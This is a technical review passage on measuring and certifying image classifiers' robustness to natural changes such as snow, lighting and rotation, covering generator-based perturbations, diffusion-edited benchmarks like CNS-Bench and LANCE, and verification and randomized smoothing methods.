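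The perturbation distribution also comes from the collected examples. If photographers record 25 lighting conditions equally often, the prior network will tend to give them similar probabilities, regardless of how often each occurs in deployment. An evaluator who knows those deployment frequencies (the operational profile) could repeat or drop training pairs to match them. Accuracy on random draws from the prior would be the probabilistic robustness score for Wong and Kolter's neighborhood, but they don't report it.

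### Learning from unpaired collections

Pairs are much harder to collect for weather, because photos of a street in sunshine and in a blizzard usually differ in more than the snow. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) need only two separate collections of images, such as street signs in sunshine and different street signs in snow. They train MUNIT, an image-translation network that splits an image into a content code and a style code. To alter an image, they keep its content code and vary the style code δ, which has between two and eight numbers.

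MUNIT learns a function G(x, δ) from a collection of sunny images and a collection of snowy ones. When x is drawn from the sunny collection and δ is random, the outputs should have the same distribution as the snowy collection. This condition does not determine which snowy image corresponds to which sunny one. If stop signs and yield signs are equally common, a model could swap the two while adding snow and still match the snowy collection. Separating content from style discourages such swaps but cannot rule them out. The model can also learn any other difference between the collections. If the snowy photographs show more country roads than the sunny ones, it may replace buildings with trees.

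In one experiment, Robey and colleagues used CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images with weather effects at five levels. They trained G on unlabeled images from level 0, which has no weather effect, and level 2. They then used G to train a classifier on labeled images from level 0. At level 5, this classifier scored 70.7% in snow and 70.1% in haze, while a classifier trained directly on labeled images from levels 0 and 2 scored 60.9% and 47.5%. At level 3, the advantage in snow was only 1.5 points.

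They also trained generators on ten ImageNet classes and used them to train classifiers on 50 other classes. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% under ImageNet-C's brightness changes and from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog. AugMix did better in fog, at 29.1%, but its reported accuracy under brightness changes is 0.56%. Random guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong in that comparison.

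A generator helps much less on images unlike those it learned from. Ordinary training gives 52.0% accuracy on snowy traffic signs. Training on random draws from a snow generator raises accuracy to 74.5% if the generator learned from those signs, but only to 62.2% if it learned from ImageNet pictures.

Robey and colleagues found that random draws usually worked better in training than gradient search. A third method, which keeps the hardest of several random draws, did about as well as plain random sampling. This may be because the published pseudocode compares the total error over a whole batch of images and keeps one draw for the batch, instead of the hardest draw for each image. Totals over many images differ little between draws, so choosing among them has little effect.

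They tested how much generator quality matters by saving MUNIT at eight points during its training. Classifiers trained with later versions were more robust. But they note that nothing guarantees that a learned model reflects natural conditions, and without paired images, an evaluator cannot measure how closely it reproduces a given real change.

### Swapping the fine style of an image

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that needs only labeled images and a StyleGAN trained on ordinary images, with no examples of the change. Some of StyleGAN's layers control coarse features, such as the pose of a face, and others control fine features, mainly colors. Gowal and colleagues find a photograph's codes for these layers, keep those for the coarse features, and replace those for the fine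 features with codes from another generated face. Codes that separate features in this way are called disentangled.

The method assumes that the fine codes have no effect on the label, which seems reasonable for smiling but would fail for hair color. Gowal and colleagues tested three other facial attributes but withheld their names as sensitive, so a reader can't judge whether the assumption holds for them. On one of these attributes, a search over fine codes reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 78.05% to 0.23%. The classifier may be extremely fragile, or the swaps may have changed the attribute. The neighborhood also leaves out real changes that the coarse codes control, such as a turn of the head.

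For the smile detector, the same kind of search reduces accuracy from 90.2% to 18.6%. Training on the hardest swaps raises accuracy under the search to 74.6%, while training on random swaps raises it only to 23.5%. Adversarial training on pixels, with an L-infinity radius of 4/255, raises it to 60.9%. Buzhinsky and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with pixel noise gave no protection against latent changes to faces. The methods differ in several ways, but one possible reason for the different results is that fine codes mostly change colors, and a pixel attack can also make small color changes.

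An experiment with colored digits shows how a generator's training data can distort random sampling. Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGANs on red, green and blue digits, then used each StyleGAN to train a linear classifier. They tested the classifiers on digits with evenly mixed colors.

| Digits used to train StyleGAN | Training on random swaps | Training on the hardest swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Colors evenly mixed | 88.55% | 85.07% |
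| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

Random swaps almost never produce a green or blue digit when 99.9% of the generator's training digits are red, but a search can still find one. If the generator reproduced its training colors in an evaluation, a classifier that failed on every green and blue digit would still have a probabilistic robustness of about 99.9%.

### Sorting less data and checking the generator

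Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes some of the main papers that build on these methods. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) removes the need to sort images into changed and unchanged collections. It pools images from several sources, such as different hospitals, and trains MUNIT to map the pool back to itself. The theory assumes access to the true transformation, but the experiments achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on several datasets with learned approximations, so an imperfect generator can be good enough for training. Generator errors matter more in an evaluation because they directly affect the score.

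Later work also offers a partial check for false changes. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) try to prove that a classifier is right on every image in a set like those Wong and Kolter define. When a proof fails because of a real counterexample, a person can inspect the image and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark of this kind, in which the generator has learned to shear handwritten digits.

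A learned perturbation distribution does not always describe real change. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), a network takes an image and its label and outputs a Gaussian distribution of perturbations designed to make a classifier fail. The frequencies of samples from this distribution reflect an attacker's aims rather than how often such perturbations occur in use.

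Examples of real change remain expensive to collect. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore prioritizes which images to test physically. It starts with images that a classifier labels correctly and ranks them by the average probability the classifier gives the true class under synthetic corruptions. In its tests, a set of corruptions was better than a set of natural transformations at finding the images that later failed. The ranking helps find failures when only a few images can be tested physically, but it selects difficult images, so their failure rate would overstate how often the classifier fails in general.

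## What do text-guided image generators add?

With a text-to-image model, an evaluator can describe a change in words instead of collecting examples or writing a program to produce it. Models such as Stable Diffusion were trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so they can depict thousands of kinds of objects in snow, in fog or on a beach.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. At each denoising step, its network predicts the remaining noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program then combines the two predictions:

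noise estimate = ε(empty) + w × [ ε(prompt) − ε(empty) ].

With w above 1, and often at 7.5, this exaggerates the prompt's effect and pulls the image towards the description.

An evaluator could use the same initial noise to generate one image from the prompt "a picture of a fox" and another from "a picture of a fox in heavy snow", then compare a classifier's predictions on the two. But the longer prompt can also change the fox's pose and the layout of the scene, and it gives no fine control over the amount of snow.

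### Turning up the snow

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by means of sliders. A slider is a set of extra weights for the generator, in a compact form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If θ stands for the generator's original weights, the new ones are

θ* = θ + s × θ_LoRA,

where s is the scale. Training pushes the network's predictions for "fox" towards its predictions for "fox in heavy snow", so the extra weights encode the difference between the two. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and a larger s should add more snow. The early steps of generation largely settle the layout, so Dünkel and colleagues switch the slider on only for the last 75% of the steps.

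They trained a separate slider for each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. The other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. For each class and shift, they generated 50 starting images and rendered each at six scales from 0 to 2.5, for a total of 420,000 images.

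The starting images are generated too, so each sequence is a neighborhood of a generated image, not of a photograph. Following *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023), Dünkel and colleagues bring the images closer to ImageNet with textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's photographs. Textual inversion raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted generated images from 68% to 74%.

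### Removing images that have lost their class

A strong enough shift can alter an image so much that it no longer shows the object it is labeled with. Dünkel and colleagues checked a sample of snow and cartoon images, with 14 graduate students labeling the hard cases. Of 2,966 images at each scale, 2,906 still counted as showing their class at scale 1, but only 2,110 did at scale 2.5. Unless such images are filtered out, bad labels alone could lower a classifier's accuracy by up to 29 points at the highest scale.

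Earlier benchmarks filtered such images by using CLIP to measure how well each one matches a text such as "a picture of a fox". However, CLIP also gives low scores to valid images that are unusual. CNS-Bench uses four tests, of which two compare the image with a text, once with the shift mentioned and once without. The other two compare the image with its scale-0 version, using image features from CLIP and DINOv2. The filter removes any image that fails at least two tests. On the labeled sample, it removed 88% of the out-of-class images and 12% of the valid ones, whereas filtering by text alone removed 90% and 36%.

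A starting image stays in the benchmark only if all six of its versions pass, which leaves 192,168 images, or 46% of the total. In a final check of 300 images, people found three that did not show their class. That 1% error rate is small compared with the 5 to 19 points that classifiers lose at scale 2.5, but it is about as large as the typical loss at scale 1.

The filter probably makes the test easier, because it discards some valid but difficult images along with the bad ones. A ResNet-50 scores 91% on the remaining images at scale 0, compared with 80% on ImageNet's validation photographs, although the choice of 100 classes also contributes to this difference.

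### Accuracy at each scale

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over the 14 shifts. The last column is the average over all six scales, including 0.5.

| Classifier | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 87% |
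| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 90% |

The ranking depends on the scale. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, is 6 points ahead of CLIP at scale 0 and level with it at scale 2, but 3 points behind at scale 2.5. ConvNeXt-B has the higher average, so an evaluator who saw only the averages would pick it even for the harshest conditions.

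Rankings can also change with scale within a single shift. Under the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer does better than the other architectures at low scales and worse at high ones, while under the cartoon style the order hardly changes. Dünkel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy at each scale instead of a single aggregate. They count two models as tied if their one-standard-error intervals overlap, which is a loose standard, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance.

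An evaluator cannot weight the scales by how often each severity occurs in use, because nobody knows how much snowfall a scale of 2 corresponds to. People who looked at the images saw a clear shift in 24% of them at scale 1, 49% at scale 1.5, 76% at scale 2 and 84% at scale 2.5. The average over six scales therefore gives two thirds of its weight to scales at which most images have no clear shift (51% of them at scale 1.5), which helps explain why the averages are so close together. Raising the scale by 0.5 also strengthened the shift only 73% of the time, according to a CLIP-based measure.

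CLIP and DINOv2 lose the least accuracy in the table, but the filter also uses tests based on both models. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained classifiers out of the filter to avoid favoring them, but the filter may have favored CLIP and DINOv2 by removing images that these two models would have misclassified.

The benchmark also records each image's failure point, the lowest scale at which a classifier mislabels it. Failures build up gradually as the snow scale increases, but many cartoon-style failures occur at about scale 1.5, possibly because "comic book" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Labeling a cartoon fox "comic book" counts as an error in the benchmark, although the label is defensible.

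Dünkel and colleagues also conclude that self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels, improves robustness more than extra labeled data does. They measure robustness by relative corruption error, the loss of accuracy as a fraction of AlexNet's. An ordinary vision transformer scores 0.93, or 0.72 with extra labeled data, and three versions with self-supervised pretraining score between 0.64 and 0.73. But DeiT3-B scores 0.61 with much the same architecture, the same labeled images and a better training recipe, so the recipe may matter as much as the pretraining.

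### Editing a real photograph

An evaluator has to edit a particular photograph to get its neighborhood. *LANCE* (language-guided counterfactual images; Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts with a program that writes a caption for the photo. A language model then changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (from a photo to a sculpture, say). A filter rejects changes that are too close in meaning to the class label.

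Stable Diffusion then has to edit the picture to match the new caption while keeping the rest the same. Prabhu and colleagues first invert the photo, finding noise from which the generator reproduces it. As the generator works, it computes attention maps, which link parts of the picture to each other and to words in the prompt. Reusing the original photo's maps during the edit keeps most things in place. A large change, such as a new background, requires reusing the maps in only a small fraction of the steps. LANCE tries several fractions and uses a CLIP-based score to choose one, so the evaluator cannot control the strength of an edit, such as how much snow to add.

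*WeatherCity* (2026) notes that image-editing methods generally lack fine control over the intensity of weather. For rain, though, *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) offers a generator with adjustable intensity and uses it to test models that label every pixel of a street scene.

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognize by context. They also measured accuracy on plain reconstructions of the photos to check whether inversion alone causes errors.

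| Classifier | Original photos | Reconstructions | Edited photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

Inversion alone barely lowers accuracy, so the drops come from the edits. But some edits make the original label wrong. Fifteen people judged 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. In a photo labeled "space bar", one edit turned the typewriter into a stapler. If the ResNet-50 would otherwise have classified the other 5% about as well as the rest, those images account for roughly 4 points of its 6-point drop. Prabhu and colleagues reply that such failures are rare, but even rare failures could explain much of a drop this small.

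LANCE produced 781 edited images, about one per original photo, before Prabhu and colleagues removed a few that raised ethical concerns. A set of this size is enough to estimate average accuracy under these edits, but estimating PR(x) for any one photo would require many edits of that photo.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It uses Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor that follows written instructions, to make ten versions of each image for each feature, such as the color of the vehicle in front. The network passes if it still meets a stated requirement, for example that a car does not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 meters. Only the Mars rover tests start from real photographs, while the driving and campus-rover tests start from images made by a fine-tuned generator.

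### Changes that nobody requested

Vendrow and colleagues describe a misleading test. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognized only 2% of the plates. The classifier failed mostly because nearly all the plates were empty, while ImageNet's usually have food on them. When the prompts used a learned word for ImageNet's kind of plate, accuracy was 90% without grass, 75% with grass, and 6% on empty plates. Photographs of real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, confirmed that the missing food was the main cause.

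Vendrow and colleagues' method generates every image from scratch, so it produces test sets for 23 shifts rather than neighborhoods. The learned words make a confound like the empty plate less likely, but the method still needs a CLIP filter. The filter's threshold for recognizing the object is strict enough to reject a fifth of real ImageNet photos. For difficult shifts, some classes have no images left, and they average only over classes with at least five. Scores for two shifts may therefore cover different classes, although they measure each shift's drop in accuracy on the same classes with and without the shift.

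A generator can make unrequested changes even when it edits an existing photo. When LANCE changed the word "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered someone's apparent race. The generator learned these associations from its training pictures. Dünkel and colleagues likewise say they cannot attribute every failure to the intended shift, because CLIP's training data contains biases.

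Recent results give some reason to doubt that better generators will reduce the problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 45.5% accurate on real photographs. One trained on images from the much newer Qwen model is only 9.9% accurate on real photographs, although it reaches 97.9% on Qwen's own images. *GenSyn10* (2026), a test set from three current generators, has a recall of 0.263 against CIFAR-10, so by that measure its images cover only about a quarter of the variety in the real ones. Neither result concerns edits of existing photos, but both suggest that more attractive images can be less varied.

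Generated images also differ from photographs in ways that people miss. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a network can easily separate real images from those of four modern generators, and *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) finds that networks can identify almost perfectly which generator made an image. CNS-Bench and LANCE compare each shifted image with a generated or reconstructed original. This cancels errors common to both images, but not those that the edit introduces.

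Two checks can catch some of an image editor's unintended changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) runs the editor with no change requested and looks at what it alters anyway. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) measures how much of an edit falls within the object it was meant to change. Both papers test models that answer questions about pictures, but the checks would also suit classifiers. The second check doesn't work for snow or fog, which should change the whole scene.

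Rendering avoids the problem of unrequested changes almost entirely. The *PUG* (2023) datasets were made with Unreal Engine, a video-game program that renders three-dimensional models. One of them has 88,328 images of objects from 151 ImageNet classes and varies a single factor at a time, such as background, size or lighting. The resulting neighborhoods contain artificial scenes, but each change is controlled exactly. A ResNet-50 that scores 81.5% on ImageNet gets 29.5% when the background varies and 13.6% when the lighting varies. Its best result for any factor is only 38.1%, so some of the loss probably comes from the rendered objects themselves. Dünkel and colleagues add that snow is hard to render and that every class needs its own three-dimensional models.

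### Test sets made of failures

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also generates its images from scratch, using Stable Diffusion to combine objects from 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. On this full pool, CLIP ViT-L/14 is about 96% accurate for backgrounds and 94% for textures and materials. The benchmark keeps only the images that four chosen classifiers, including CLIP ViT-L/14, all mislabel. After human checks, 4,835 images remain, and CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 0% on them because the filter removed every image it labeled correctly.

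Classifiers that weren't used to select the images also do badly. For example, ResNet-101's accuracy falls from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6% on ImageNet-D. But the selection can produce drops like this without any unusual backgrounds. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 68.0% to 11.1%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D is 21.9%, so the selected real photographs were harder for it than the selected generated images.

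Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that generated images expose the failures of new models about as well as real ones do, and at lower cost. This reasonably supports using ImageNet-D as a collection of hard cases, but it does not make the error rate a probability, because the rate depends on which four classifiers were used to select the images. Their finding that training methods such as AugMix help on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-D has the same limitation. A method could prevent many errors across the full pool and still fail on the few images that all four classifiers misclassified.

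LANCE does not select images by whether a classifier fails on them, so its accuracy is an average over the edits that its language model proposes and its filters accept. SeFaR's first round makes 1,000 edits for each feature, ten for each of 100 images that the network handles correctly, and the share of failures among them would estimate the failure probability under the editor's own distribution. Mozumder and colleagues then set aside most of the combinations of feature and requirement that produced no failures and aim later edits at features that did cause them, so failure rates from the later rounds are too high to serve as estimates for the feature as a whole. Ten edits are also too few for a precise estimate on any single image. If none of them causes a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on that image's failure probability is still 26%.

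## Can robustness over these neighborhoods be proved rather than sampled?

Successful samples can lower the upper bound on a failure probability, but never to zero. A proof can sometimes lower it to zero because it covers every image in the neighborhood, including those never generated.

PRoA and CC-Cert give statistical bounds on the failure probability, which may be wrong with a small chance δ. A proved bound has no such chance of error. It might establish, for example, that a classifier is right on between 80% and 85% of the images in a neighborhood, under a stated distribution. A proof that the classifier is right on every image in the neighborhood establishes worst-case robustness. PR(x) is then 100% under every distribution on the neighborhood, so nobody has to choose one. However, such a proof is impossible if the neighborhood contains even one misclassified image, however rare.

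### Following a line through two networks

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) proves bounds on probabilities for a simple latent neighborhood, the straight line between two codes, with every point on the line equally likely. In one experiment, the two codes belong to a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and the codes in between produce images of the head at intermediate angles.

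The generator and the classifier both consist of layers that multiply and add, alternating with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The multiply-and-add layers keep a straight segment straight, but a ReLU unit bends it where the unit's input changes sign. The method cuts the segment at each bend and divides its probability between the pieces in proportion to their lengths. For example, if a unit's input rises from −1 to 3 along a piece with probability 0.4, the bend comes a quarter of the way along, and the new pieces get 0.1 and 0.3.

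Following every piece to the end would give the exact answer, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The method, called ApproxLine, therefore replaces each run of short neighboring pieces with a box. The box stores the pieces' combined probability and the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, but not where the pieces lie inside it.

Suppose that a line ends up as two boxes and one segment, and that the classifier chooses the class with the higher score.

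| Part of the line | Probability | Score for the right class | Score for the wrong class | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 0.70 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | always right |
| Second box | 0.05 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.2 to 1.8 | undecided |
| Segment | 0.25 | falls steadily from 3 to 1 | rises steadily from 1 to 4 | right, then wrong |

The correct class starts the segment 2 points ahead and ends it 3 points behind, so the scores cross two fifths of the way along. Inputs with a total probability of 0.10 are therefore provably classified correctly, and inputs with a total probability of 0.15 are provably misclassified. The lower bound on PR is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80, and adding the undecided 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.85. An evaluator could narrow the gap by following the pieces in the second box exactly, but this would use more memory.

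Putting the whole line into one box at the start would save even more memory, but it would prove almost nothing. A box that contains a face looking left and a face looking right also contains their average, an image of the two faces superimposed, which the classifier may well misclassify. The same is true of any convex shape, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Most scalable verification methods use convex shapes, and the ones Mirman and colleagues tried on these lines proved nothing.

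The main experiment with ApproxLine used CelebA faces, a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a detector with 24,676 neurons that recognizes 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". For 100 pairs of matching photographs, ApproxLine's bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and it took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and sampling often reached the 60-second time limit. However, the comparison put sampling at a disadvantage by requiring an interval only 0.002 wide at 99.99% confidence. If the true probability is one half, that takes nearly four million samples, while an interval 0.1 wide at the same confidence takes about 1,500.

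Mirman and colleagues proved that a detector's output for at least 32 of 40 facial attributes never changed as a head turned. When they added a mustache to a face, they proved the same for 30 attributes. For the attribute "no beard", they proved that the probability of a consistent answer was between 0.83522 and 0.83528. But a detector that stops reporting "no beard" as a mustache appears isn't clearly wrong, and a precise bound on consistency doesn't show which answer is right.

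A line also covers very little of a latent neighborhood. The latent noise described earlier moves a code in hundreds of directions at once, so the probability that it lands exactly on a line chosen in advance is zero.

### Verifying a learned generator and a classifier together

Wu and colleagues cover more directions at once, and they aim for proofs without exceptions. They join a generator like Wong and Kolter's to the classifier to make a single network. The image x is fixed and only the code varies. They then try to prove that

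h( g(μ(x) + σ(x)u, x) ) = y for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ r,

where u has eight numbers and r is the radius.

A verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, can handle a ReLU unit by treating its two straight parts as separate cases. But image generators usually end in sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that keep color values between 0 and 1. A sigmoid has no straight parts, so the verifier can't split it into cases this way, and there is one sigmoid for each color value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

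Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. Any proof that succeeds with these bounds also holds for the real network, but a failed proof may rest on values the network can never produce. When a proof fails, the verifier returns a possible counterexample, and the program checks whether its values lie on the sigmoid curves. If they do, the classifier really fails. Otherwise, the program adds bounds, each made of two straight parts, that exclude the false counterexample, and tries again. For one pair of small MNIST networks, this refinement raised the average radius they could prove from 0.139 to 0.157 and the average time from 8 to 84 seconds.

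The evaluation used the first 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of change and limited each proof to 20 minutes. Some of the results follow.

| Learned change | Proved at r = 0.1 | Proved at r = 0.2 | Proved at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

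An image without a proof may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time. The rows also don't show which change is hardest for a classifier, because each generator has its own scale.

These radii cover little of what the generator produces at random. Even if r limits each of the eight numbers separately, which is the more generous reading, only about one standard normal draw in 2,000 falls within r = 0.5. Coverage may be better if only one of the eight numbers visibly affects the image, which is plausible for a change as simple as shear. The proof would then cover about 38% of the visible variation. Either way, a proof for a small radius gives little information about PR(x) under the generator's full distribution.

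Models with similar average accuracy can differ widely in how often a verifier can prove them robust. Wu and colleagues compared two training methods on sheared digits. Invariant risk minimization, which is meant to find features that work across several environments, gave 78.7% accuracy on generated images, and adversarial training on pixels gave 79.5%. At r = 0.1, however, the verifier proved robustness for 37.0% of images with invariant risk minimization and 73.8% with adversarial training. Ordinary training gave 62.4%, so adversarial training on pixels helped, but training on the generator's own images helped more, at 86.6%.

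The shear experiment is also the basis of a benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural network verifiers. The 2026 contest included 72 tasks from this benchmark, with an average of five minutes for each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Verifiers can have bugs. On the contest's main set of 3,373 tasks, the judges recorded one incorrect result for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include answers with missing counterexamples. When a verifier reports a failure, anyone can check it by running the network on the image, but a claim that no failure exists has no such quick check. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope that the contest will eventually require verifiers to produce proofs of such claims.

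### Choosing a direction that changes one thing

The images on a line between two codes may differ in unexpected ways. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, note that a face may change gender as it turns, and that a digit rotated by 90 degrees may appear between an upright digit and one rotated by 30 degrees. Their method, GCert, moves one image's code in a direction that should change a single feature, such as whether the eyes are open. It then certifies every image up to a chosen distance along that direction.

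The method requires independence, meaning that nothing else changes along the direction. To find suitable directions, Yuan and colleagues calculate how fast each color value changes with each number in the code. They break this table of rates, called the Jacobian, into perpendicular directions and discard those with almost no visible effect. To change only the eyes, they also remove any part of the direction that would alter the rest of the face.

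The method also requires continuity. The image must change gradually, so that the line contains every intermediate image and no others. Yuan and colleagues encourage this by retraining the generator. They choose two codes and a point between them, and penalize the generator if its image at that point is far from the corresponding blend of the two end images. (A minus sign in the published formula seems to be a misprint.)

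Neither step guarantees what the method needs. The Jacobian describes the generator's behavior only near one code, so a direction that changes only the eyes at first may change the mouth further along. Gradual change doesn't ensure that only the intended property changes, since a generator could smoothly thicken a digit's strokes while turning it. The retraining penalty also rewards superimposed images, although the generator's original training discourages them. Yuan and colleagues ran 10,000 checks on digits that had been moved, turned, resized or sheared, and found the change within the intended range every time. This check would detect a digit turned too far, but it would not detect that the generator had skipped an angle.

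Exact proofs are computationally practical along a line, because each straight piece can cross a ReLU unit's bend only once. Yuan and colleagues could therefore combine GCert with exact verifiers as well as with Mirman and colleagues' method. They used Mirman and colleagues' method to test a network that predicts whether two photographs show the same person. On 100 pairs from CelebA, they proved that its prediction stays the same on 97.6% to 100% of the line when the head turns, but on only 60.3% to 69.7% when the eyes open or close or glasses appear.

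Yuan and colleagues also compared GCert with DeepG, which derives limits on each pixel's value from the formula for a rotation. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, a pixel's possible values span 0.120 on average with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to GCert's greater precision, but some of it could come from true rotations that GCert leaves out. DeepG's limits allow for every true rotation, along with some images that are not rotations, while GCert's allow only for images its generator produces.

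### Guarantees for an averaged classifier

Randomized smoothing can also give a guarantee against transformations, if the copies that vote are randomly transformed instead of noisy. The vote acts as a new classifier. For brightness, its answer is the label that h gives most often to x + b, where b is a single number, added to every color value and drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, the new classifier gives the same answer for every brightness change up to

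σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 90%, the limit is 0.128.

This is because brightening the image by a before the vote only moves the center of the bell curve by a. The winning label's share is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ), which stays above one half as long as a is below the limit.

If the winning label is correct, the same 90% is also the probabilistic robustness of the original classifier h under this distribution. So h fails on 10% of draws, whereas the averaged classifier doesn't fail on any brightness change within the limit. The bell curve and its width σ are design choices for the averaged classifier and don't describe how lighting varies in use.

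The guarantee covers every member of the neighborhood, but it has a small chance of being wrong because the evaluator estimates p from samples. Yuan and colleagues consider this less desirable for security-critical uses, although the evaluator can reduce that chance to as little as one in a million by drawing more samples. A more serious drawback is that the guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, so a deployed system has to run the original network many times for each image.

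### Why rotation is harder than brightness

The argument for brightness requires that two changes in a row equal one larger change. Brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3, as long as no color value reaches its maximum. Rotations don't combine exactly, because most points of a rotated image fall between the original pixels, so the program has to interpolate, or average neighboring values.

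For example, shifting the pixel row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and a second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single one-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, which is much sharper. Two rotations likewise blur an image more than one rotation by the combined angle, so rotating the image before the vote does more than move the center of the bell curve.

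Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, bound the L2 size of this interpolation error and smooth the classifier over pixel noise so that it can tolerate an error of that size. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) certifies a small L2 ball around the rotated image at each angle on a fine grid. If the balls include the images at all the angles in between, the whole range is covered. On ImageNet, TSS certifies the correct label for 30.4% of images under rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. PRoA certifies 57.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but it allows failures on up to 5% of angles.

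*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to more complicated changes by training a network to approximate them, so the quality of the approximation matters. *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers combinations of simpler changes, such as blur and translation. It bounds how fast the averaged classifier's output can change as the parameters of these changes vary, and its ImageNet results are comparable to those of earlier methods.

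### How large the networks can be

Smoothing only has to run the network, so it works on ImageNet classifiers of any ordinary size. Proofs that follow the calculations inside a network are much more limited in the size of network they can handle. The networks in the shear benchmark have between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters, according to both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and the 2026 report, while a ResNet-50 has about 25 million.

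Some contest networks that include a generator are larger, with up to 68 million parameters. Their generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Only five input numbers vary, each within a small range. The largest network in the contest, with 138 million parameters, classifies ImageNet photographs under changes to individual pixels. In 2026, the winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main tasks, but the overall results don't show which of the largest tasks the verifiers solved.

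The neighborhoods can also be tiny. In one benchmark, a camera in a room moves by around 0.01 millimeters or turns by around 0.00025 degrees.

### The images a generator leaves out

A proof over generated images covers only what the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well the generator captures the real change, and Yuan and colleagues say that GCert can't certify a change that its generator never saw in training. DeepG avoids this problem because it works from the formula for a rotation, but nobody has such a formula for changes like snow on a street sign.

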